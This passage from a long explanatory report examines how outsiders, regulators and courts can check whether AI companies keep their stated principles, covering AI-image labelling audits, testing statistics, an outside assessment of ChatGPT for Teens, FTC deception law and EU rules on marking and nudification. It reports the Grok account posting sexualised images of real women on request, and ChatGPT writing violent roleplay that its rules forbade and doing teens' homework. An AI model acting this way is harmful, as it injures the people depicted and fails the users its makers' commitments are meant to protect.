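| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI images that researchers found in search results | About half labelled on TikTok; 23% of 13 posts on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms | 169 labelled, or 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it; all eight removed the metadata |
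| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on the same five platforms | From 14% labelled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports the smallest test. Reporters confirmed that the video had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, then posted it with each platform's default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to open. One video can't establish a failure rate, but the metadata result was the same on all eight platforms, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

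The Post also found gaps in OpenAI's own labeling. Viewers can see Sora's visible watermark without the platform's help, which gives it an advantage over hidden marks. But subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some videos without it, and the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata.

Indicator posted enough material in its first audit to compare platforms. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is harder to excuse because they needed no agreement with another company to do so. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress.

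By the second audit, every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports labelling rates of about 50% for YouTube and about a third for TikTok, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether an item was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device Indicator used to upload it. Part of Instagram's problem may be that Meta's generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials to its pictures, although Meta helps run the coalition behind the credentials.

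For its audit, AI Forensics instead searched for AI images that other people had posted. This is closer to what users see, but researchers can count only the fakes they recognise. If they missed the most convincing ones, the true share with a label could be lower than half. Indicator knew the origin of everything it posted, so its percentages are more reliable, but they cover only tools from companies that had promised to mark their output.

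In May 2024, according to Indicator, a LinkedIn vice-president committed the company to an experience in which "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". Two years later LinkedIn shared first place in these results, but still missed a third of the test items. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said it was important to help people know when photorealistic content came from AI. Instagram kept that principle in its policy but did not follow it in practice. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, called for provenance details at scale, stronger detection tools and a separate set of rules on AI content.

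Technical difficulty explains only part of this, because some platforms already have the information a label needs. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

### What does a missing label tell a viewer?

Losses add up at each step between generator and viewer. Suppose that 60% of synthetic images are marked, 80% of those marks survive, and platforms label 30% of the images that still have one. Out of 1,000 synthetic images, 600 would be marked, 480 would keep the mark, and 144, or about 14%, would be labeled.

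Suppose that half of all images are synthetic and that no real photograph is labelled by mistake. For every 1,000 unlabelled real photographs, there are then 856 unlabelled synthetic images, so an unlabelled image is still synthetic about 46% of the time (856 out of 1,856). The chance was 50% before the viewer looked for a label, so not finding one is almost no help.

If *p* is the share of images that are synthetic and *q* is the share of synthetic images that are labelled, the chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*).

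| Change to the example | Synthetic images with a label | Chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 46% |
| Every mark survives | 18% | 45% |
| Every generator adds a mark | 24% | 43% |
| Platforms display every surviving mark | 48% | 34% |
| Every mark survives and platforms display them all | 60% | 29% |

With these numbers, a perfectly durable watermark would barely change what viewers learn, while full display by platforms would more than triple the share of synthetic images with a label. The last row shows that even if platforms do all they can by reading marks, more than a quarter of unlabelled images will be synthetic as long as 40% of synthetic images come from tools that don't add marks.

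The three starting percentages are invented. Indicator's 33% can't replace the 30% for display, because a failure at any of the three steps could leave an item in its audit unlabeled. The example also uses the same percentages for all images. Someone who wants to deceive people has reason to choose a generator that adds no mark, so labels are probably rarer on deceptive images, where they matter most.

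### What can a label replace?

A label can partly replace a product limit when the danger is that viewers will believe a false picture. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage that found labels were effective at telling people that content was fake. If a platform clearly labels a synthetic picture of an explosion, people can share it as satire or illustration with less risk of a panic. A limit on photorealism would prevent both the panic and the satire. But using a label instead is reasonable only where the label appears, and a company that makes phones or image generators can't promise that the networks where people post will show it.

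Labels also don't cover every deception. Someone who answers a call from a cloned voice has no file to upload to check for a watermark, even if the software that made the voice added one, and no platform to add a warning.

A mark can help a person depicted without consent prove that an image is fake, and it may show which company's tool made it. It usually won't lead her to the person responsible, because the White House commitment doesn't require marks to identify the user. Leaving the user out protects the privacy of everyone who uses these tools innocently.

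Labels don't stop anyone from making or sharing an image. In January 2026 the @Grok account replied to public requests by posting sexualised pictures of real women under its own name. Anyone who read the thread could see that an AI had made the pictures, which is as clear a label as any company has promised, but this did not protect the women.

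## How can an outsider check whether a principle still holds?

Reuters' reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves, and Indicator tested labels by posting AI images on social networks. Neither needed a leak or the company's permission. The same approach works for most principles about what a product does:

1. Write down the exact words, with the date, the speaker and any qualifiers.
2. Save the page and compare it with earlier and later versions.
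3. Turn the words into a prediction about the product, and decide beforehand what would count as a failure.
4. Test the prediction on every product, version and region that the words cover, with enough trials to tell a change from luck.
5. Put the same requests to rival products.
6. Show the company the results and ask for comment.
7. Repeat the test later, especially after a new model or a promised fix.

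The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, took most of these steps when it tested ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the product's launch on 18 August 2026. The report is a useful example partly because some of its conclusions are stronger than others.

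### Keep the words before they change

*GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, shows what to record when saving a company's statement. It lists the dates when OpenAI released the model (9 July) and last updated the document under review (23 July), and when the reviewers assessed that document (4 August). It also links to an archived copy, so anyone who disputes the review can read the same text.

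The simplest tool is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages and lets anyone add one. It doesn't visit every page every day, so it usually shows only that an edit happened between two dates. It also handles some interactive pages badly, so a PDF or screenshot is a useful backup.

Open Terms Archive's software regularly downloads the terms of many online services, converts them to plain text and publishes each change, so readers can see which words a company added or deleted. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, monitors AI companies' policy pages. In early 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website, and Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. A deletion is a good reason to question a company, but it doesn't prove that the company has changed its position.

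The Intercept found a more important edit in January 2024. OpenAI had dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI described this revision only as clearer and more specific to each service.

Companies also revise technical documents after publishing them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and within three weeks had removed a chart and corrected some health scores from a misconfigured test. The card's change log records both edits, which is good practice, but a reader needs an old copy to see the original version.

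### Turn the words into a prediction

OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to place people in the teen version automatically if its system estimates they are under 18 "or they state their age is between 13 and 17". It did not specify where they must state their age. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

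OpenAI broke its promise if "state" includes telling the chatbot one's age, but not if it means entering an age at sign-up. The part about estimates commits OpenAI to even less, because it doesn't specify how soon or how reliably the system will recognise a teenager. Testers should therefore publish their chosen reading before they test, or they may be tempted to pick the one that suits the result. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* did part of this by listing the Institute's open questions before it had tested the new version.

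The table turns some of OpenAI's statements about teen accounts into predictions and gives the Institute's results.

| OpenAI's statement | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No first-person sexual or violent roleplay, "even if it is non-graphic" | ChatGPT refuses both | It refused sexual roleplay but narrated scenes with guns |
| Homework reminders "redirect them toward Study Mode" | A teen who pastes in homework gets tutoring instead of answers | The reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then did the homework in all 80 |
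| Parents can choose when new chats "start in Study mode" | New chats start there | They did, but deleting "@study" from a message switched it off |
| ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings | It claims no likes or fears | It named a favourite colour and described simulated fears |

The violent roleplay is the clearest breach, because OpenAI's rule covers even non-graphic scenes, and ChatGPT said it would keep the violence non-graphic and then wrote one. OpenAI kept to its wording on Study mode, but a parent could easily mistake the schedule for a lock.

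A test should cover everything the statement covers. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT and the video app Sora together and found that Sora's safeguards for teenagers were less robust than ChatGPT's, so a test of ChatGPT alone would have given too favourable a picture of OpenAI. Results can also vary by region. The Institute ran all its 2026 tests from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they don't show what happens in Europe. Testing a rule like X's, which blocked some images only "where it's illegal", would require accounts in at least two countries with different laws.

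Comparing rival products shows whether a failure is limited to one company. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI together and found that all four consistently missed signs of mental health conditions in young people. The 2026 test included no such comparison with other general chatbots. However, the Institute noted that some mental health apps for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. This shows that a faster alert is possible, though such apps have a much narrower purpose than ChatGPT.

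### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a company says its image generator refuses a certain request, and a tester makes the request 60 times without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

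If an image generator refuses all 60 forbidden requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this bound, so 300 trials without a failure leave room for a rate of about 1%, and 3,000 for about 0.1%. Sixty refusals are compatible with a failure rate of 2%, which would mean 20,000 forbidden images for every million attempts.

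Finding a change takes more trials than finding a failure. The usual standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's "power") while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rates before and after are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *m* is their average, each batch needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Failure rate falls from 80% to | Trials needed in each batch |
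|---|---|
| 50% | 39 |
| 65% | 138 |
| 70% | 294 |
| 75% | 1,094 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. Reuters' two rounds with Grok were so small that they had only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65%.

### When do 60 prompts count as 60 trials?

The arithmetic assumes that each trial is independent. If someone sends ten different prompts six times each, the six answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and finding no failures is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 16%. Writing 60 different prompts is usually better.

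When a company classifies whole accounts, the sample size is the number of accounts tested, not the number of prompts sent. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days to see whether OpenAI would recognise its supposed 19-year-olds as children. But OpenAI classifies accounts, and the Institute used only "several" of them. None was moved out of the adult version, but if there were five, OpenAI could still be catching up to 45% of such accounts within a week. The result shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after repeatedly giving their age, but not how often this happens.

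Accounts also differ in ways that testers may not notice. ChatGPT can draw on memories of earlier chats, and free and paying users may get different models. The gradual rollout of the teen version was expected to take two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The Institute therefore first had to confirm that its accounts were using that version. During one conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked a tester to choose between two answers from "a new version of ChatGPT". Two accounts with identical settings may therefore get different versions on the same day. Testers should record the plan, settings, model name, date and time, and spread the prompts over several new accounts.

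A model's name is not enough to identify it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. In the same card's results, GPT-5.5 Instant failed on a difficult test of sexual content 16.4% of the time in its original version, 1.1% after its May update and 3% after its June update. Someone who tested it in April and again in July might have credited a new policy with an improvement that came from an update.

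Documentation can also arrive late. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported safety tests for an update to ChatGPT's default model, more than three weeks after users had received it.

### Did the teen version make ChatGPT safer?

The Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table compares the answers on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The last column is a rough estimate of how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, assuming the 201 answers in each period are independent.

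| Share of answers that | Before | After | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 3% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | 4% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% | 48% |
| Suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 2% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | 1% |

After the launch, ChatGPT became less likely to name a hotline and more likely to suggest a trusted adult. The Institute stresses in its summary that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. That figure is correct, but ChatGPT had missed 23% before the launch, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a decline is stronger for hotlines and urgent language, although even these estimates slightly overstate it because many prompts belonged to longer sequences.

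The comparison also can't show that the teen version caused the changes. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between its two rounds. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main models on 6 August, during the first round, so the "before" results probably mix two generations of model. It would be better to test teen and adult accounts side by side in both rounds. If hotline referrals fell equally for both, the new model would be a more likely cause than the teen version.

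The most disputed result concerns parental alerts. The Institute opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In tests that ran for weeks, parents received four. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

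OpenAI reviewed a draft and gave the Institute another explanation: accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It then added this to a help page. The Institute checked, found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion. Fowler (2026), a member of the Institute, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the Institute saw failures "well beyond that window".

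Those failures count against OpenAI, but the Institute doesn't say how many accounts were involved. Its theory about history also has a weakness, because the accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had also been linked for weeks. A tester could separate the effect of history from that of linking time by linking an account, using it only for homework for a week and then disclosing a crisis. An alert would be evidence against the history theory. Either way, parents now know about a delay that OpenAI's help page had not mentioned, which is a good reason to ask a company for comment.

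The Youth AI Safety Institute has its own interests, since it campaigns on children's safety and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the protections work. The Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, but that they have no control over its findings. Publishing the method and prompt counts helps readers judge the work. It would help more to publish every prompt and answer, except any that could help someone hurt themselves.

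The results may already be out of date. They appeared on 7 October, the day OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to its GPT-6 models. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of the month OpenAI also tightened what ChatGPT may tell teenagers about weapons and promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. A retest should keep the old prompts for comparison and add new ones for the new rules.

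### How to read a company's own tests

OpenAI began publishing separate test scores for users under 18 in August 2026. A score of 1 means that every answer met its standards for teenagers. That month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, reportedly scored 0.904 in October. That drop of 0.08 means the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

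The score for emotional reliance, which roughly measures whether a model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally, may have worsened more. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the score fell from 0.927 to 0.734, meaning failures rose from about 7% to 27%. It also reports declines on sexual content, self-harm and gore, although GPT-6 Luna resisted attempts to get around its rules better than the older generation did. Readers can check all these figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card of 7 October, which has a section on users under 18.

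Four questions help in reading such scores.

*Do the scores come from the same card?* OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, so readers should use the older model's score as printed in the newer card. OpenAI's image tests had the same problem. 华尔街见闻 gives the older model's score as 0.927, which matches the August card, so a change in the test is less likely to explain the fall.

*How many conversations did the company test?* OpenAI's August table for under-18s gives no sample sizes. By the formula above, it takes about 130 conversations with each model to reliably detect a fall from 0.984 to 0.904.

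*Did the company test the model or the whole product?* In August, OpenAI ran its main content tests on models without ChatGPT's filters. OpenAI says its September test of GPT-6 Astra for under-18s was run "with U18 protections in place". If the filters work, users may never see the content that led to a bad score in the first kind of test.

A failure rate depends on how hard the test prompts were. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases, so a 9.6% failure rate doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, scoring 0.901 against 0.967, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI said it would investigate why the results differed, which outsiders can't do because they don't have the data from real use.

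The October scores are a warning sign, but they don't prove that ChatGPT now gives teenagers sexual material. They still mean that nobody should rely on the Institute's finding that ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, because the Institute tested ChatGPT before GPT-6 Luna arrived. The October scores may also describe an old version, since *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of system cards, shows another update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October.

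### What do scorecards measure?

Published scorecards save readers a lot of work, but most grade what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led team, uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose about their models, such as their training data and how people use them. Because the index measures disclosure, a company can score well by candidly describing a weak safeguard.

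The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is broader. A panel of experts grades companies on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and current harms, using public documents, companies' answers to a survey and some test results. Because the overall grade combines these subjects, a company with excellent plans for catastrophic risks might score well even if its filter for fake nudes is poor.

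AIAL grades only one document, OpenAI's public summary of the data behind GPT-5.6 Luna. In one part of the review, the document scores 87% for transparency and 66% for usefulness. These scores apply to the summary and can't be used to predict what the model will refuse.

Company documents are good evidence when a principle is about disclosure, such as a promise to publish safety tests, but much weaker evidence of behaviour. OpenAI updated its written rules so that ChatGPT would act less like a friend to teenagers, and the Youth AI Safety Institute then repeated 168 prompts on the subject with two accounts. A scorecard of written policies would have recorded an improvement, but most answers were functionally identical to those from before the update. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before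 and after the update.

### What should outsiders leave untested?

Some predictions are illegal to test. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, even if an AI made them, and good intentions may not be a defence. Nobody should try to generate such images to see whether a filter works. A tester who comes across one should stop, avoid copying or sharing it, and report it to the police or a child protection hotline.

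To test for sexual images of adults, testers can use photographs of volunteers who understand the test and can withdraw, as Reuters did. They don't need to ask for nudity. If a generator readily puts a clothed volunteer in a bikini after being told that the person objects, it has already failed a rule against doing so. Testers should delete the images afterwards and avoid publishing prompts that others could copy. They should also check the company's terms, which may forbid such tests, as OpenAI's do.

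Because of these limits, outsiders must rely on companies for evidence about some of the most serious harms. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.966 on its difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, before the product's other filters were applied. A member of the public cannot lawfully run the equivalent test on an image generator, so only someone with legal authority to run it or to demand the company's records can check such a figure.

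## Can the law hold a company to what it said?

A test can show that a company has departed from what it said, but it can't make the company act. Regulators and courts sometimes can. They may enforce the company's own statement, on the grounds that it misled customers, or a duty that legislators have imposed on every company, whatever it promised.

### What makes a broken promise deceptive?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. It still uses the test it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). Under this test, the company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The statement, omission or practice must also be "material", meaning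 likely to affect which product people choose or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company actually deceived anyone.

The test works very differently on a broad value, a specific claim about the present and a forecast.

OpenAI lists acting with care among the five values in its Model Spec. That value makes almost no claim that could be false. The FTC generally doesn't pursue honest opinions or puffery, which is exaggerated praise that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But context can turn praise into a claim. In the 1970s the company Jay Norris argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase made the company's other, grossly exaggerated claims more believable. An AI company that calls itself responsible alongside false safety claims could have the same problem.

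A claim like "Every image is watermarked" is much easier to enforce. Anyone with a detector can look for a counterexample, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material, since companies usually advertise what they think customers care about. OpenAI made such a claim when it said that, at launch, all of Sora's outputs carried a visible watermark. The Washington Post found exceptions within weeks, so an investigator would have to establish whether they already existed on launch day.

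OpenAI could also argue that the watermark didn't matter to its customers. A watermark protects the people who watch a video, but the customer is the person who makes it, who may well prefer a copy without one. The presumption of materiality would help the FTC here, but the same problem arises with other promises, since deception law protects people who choose a product because of a false claim. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her didn't choose the product, and she may never have read its maker's promises.

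A forecast is not deceptive just because it fails to come true. OpenAI said ChatGPT would offer erotica from December 2025, but it never did. To call that deceptive, the FTC would probably have to show that OpenAI didn't believe its forecast or misrepresented the basis for it. Companies that change their plans honestly therefore usually avoid liability for deception. The risk is greater if customers have already paid, because the FTC counts failing to perform promised services as a deceptive practice. Leaving the old promise on the company's website is also risky, because it can become a false statement about the present.

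### What happened when a photo app broke its word

The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever, shows what this kind of enforcement can achieve. Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

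Everalbum settled without paying a fine, but it had to delete the photographs and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Losing a model can do an AI company more harm than a modest fine.

From May 2018, Everalbum had given a real choice to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, which all had laws on biometric data. The company kept its word where a specific duty applied and broke it elsewhere, which is limited but useful evidence that such duties work.

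The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, then can seek large fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. State attorneys general can move faster under their own consumer laws. New Mexico won its $375 million verdict against Meta on the grounds that the company had misled consumers. Virginia and Oregon are now suing Elon Musk's companies, partly over the companies' statements about Grok in January 2026.

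### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The inquiry became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a "self-regulatory" accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

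The demands run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An investigator with both the marketing and the internal records can compare what a company told customers with what it knew, which outsiders can almost never do.

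In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them, and that more organisations would receive them. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The inquiry concerns safety incidents, and nothing reported so far suggests that it covers rules on generated images.

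### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to be more careful about what they tell investors than what they tell customers. US securities law requires a company going public to disclose the serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if its filing misstates or omits something important. The law protects many honest forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but not those a company makes in an initial public offering.

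SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at the equivalent of more than €460 million in the filing for its offering, Clubic reports. Yet xAI answered Reuters' questions about Grok with "Legacy Media Lies". The contrast suggests that SpaceX took the problem seriously when addressing investors, who could sue if the filing was wrong.

But the figure measures a possible cost to shareholders, not the harm to the people in the pictures, and it isn't an admission that xAI broke the law. Disclosure also protects the company, since investors can't easily complain later about a risk it warned them of. According to Curi, Anthropic similarly told investors in October that the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

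### Which duties are in force?

By December 2026, several laws applied to AI-generated images regardless of what the companies had promised. The table covers the main ones in the EU, the United States and Britain.

| Law | Main duty | Who must comply | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
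| EU AI Act, nudification | Do not supply or use AI to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers, and those who use a system for this purpose | 2 December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Do not publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | People who publish them; platforms for the removal duty | May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
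| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and take it down | Platforms and search engines | March 2025 for illegal content |
| Intimate image offences, England and Wales | Do not share or create such images without consent | Individuals | January 2024 for sharing, February 2026 for creating |

The EU's AI Act originally required companies to mark AI-generated content from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market four more months, and that extension has just run out. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies don't have to mark content that was circulating before August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

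The marks must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and tools that merely assist with standard editing are exempt (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Apple's Clean Up might qualify when it removes a speck of dust, but Extend, which generates new scenery, probably would not. The Commission has published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, but signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

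The duty turns much of the companies' 2023 pledge on marking into law. It applies to the company that provides the generator. A separate provision requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is one. As with the pledge, neither rule requires a social network to show viewers the marks it receives, and most labelling fails at that step.

**Nudification.** The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. It covers tools that companies intend for nudification. It also covers a general tool if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make nudified images with it without significant technical changes, and its provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

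This second case is the one that matters for chatbots such as Grok. A provider's safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them, so a clause in its usage policy is not enough. Evidence such as Reuters' January comparison, in which three rival products refused every request and Grok complied with most, could show what the state of the art was. The provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report, so careful outside tests may carry some legal weight.

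However, the ban covers less than X promised in January. It applies only to realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. The European Union explicitly left out partly nude pictures that show neither. X had said the Grok account would not edit real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The ban would allow most such pictures, so X's promise still matters even in the EU.

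The US act has a similarly narrow definition and applies to publishing images, not making them. The criminal law of England and Wales also covers making an intimate image, and its broader definition can include a picture of someone in nothing but underwear, though it is less clear whether a bikini counts.

### Who enforces the European rules?

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the nudification ban, and €15 million or 3% for failing to mark content. According to Jarovsky, whichever amount is higher applies to large companies, and whichever is lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million under the ban, while a nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could owe at most €70,000. Fines alone may not deter a small site whose whole business is illegal. Authorities can also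 order a system off the market, but they first have to find whoever runs it.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That was only the day after the ban began, so it is weak evidence of how well the ban will be enforced. The Commission is still consulting on its guidelines for the ban, until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

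Large companies will mostly deal with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. It has sole authority over AI systems built into very large platforms and, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Grok inside X falls into the first group and the standalone Grok app appears to fall into the second, so xAI can't easily exploit differences between regulators. National authorities will oversee most sites that run on someone else's model.

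### What has happened in the investigations of X?

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026 after large numbers of sexualised images made by Grok appeared on X. Neither has reached a decision on Grok.

Ofcom is closer to a ruling. In October it moved on to deciding whether X met its legal duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, and X then changed its systems. Ofcom will keep monitoring those age checks but has narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. X has therefore fixed one fault under pressure from a regulator, months before any ruling.

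The Commission's investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described its controls as managed.

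The omission matters beyond this case because the amended AI Act makes these same risk reports the starting point for assessing AI built into very large platforms. If X can leave Grok out, regulators start without an account of Grok's risks. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, but the system relies on platforms to describe their own risks honestly, and Vergnolle asks how well that can work if they choose which services to describe.

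Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. This is a strong point about X, which had a duty to assess its risks long before Grok's image editor existed, but a weaker one about small nudification sites, which do not count as very large platforms and never had that duty.

### Do penalties teach companies to promise less?

If a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise but not for staying silent, its lawyers will tell it to stay silent. Some of the changes in wording since 2025 look like the result of such advice. OpenAI changed "all outputs" to "many outputs" in describing Sora's watermark and made its system cards for images less detailed, and xAI's successor now refers to "explicit" images where X had referred to bikinis. None of these companies cited legal risk as the reason, and OpenAI may have been describing its product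 more accurately, which deception law is supposed to encourage.

Safety claims help to sell products, though, so a company that stays silent loses some sales. It loses the fewest by dropping promises that protect strangers in other people's photographs rather than customers, so those promises will probably go first.

The FTC can act against a company that promises nothing if the company's practices are unfair, though unfairness is harder to prove than a false statement. Under the FTC's advertising guidance, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

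Specific duties are a better answer, because a company can't avoid them by saying less. X would be subject to the EU's nudification ban even if it had never mentioned nudification. But duties come later than company promises and cover less. The ban began almost eleven months after X's promise and leaves out most of the bikini pictures that X had promised to stop. Legislators have to draft a rule that is fair to every company, including makers of medical software and virtual fitting rooms, while a company can quickly announce a stricter rule for its own product. It makes sense to use duties for the minimum and deception law for whatever a company claims beyond it.

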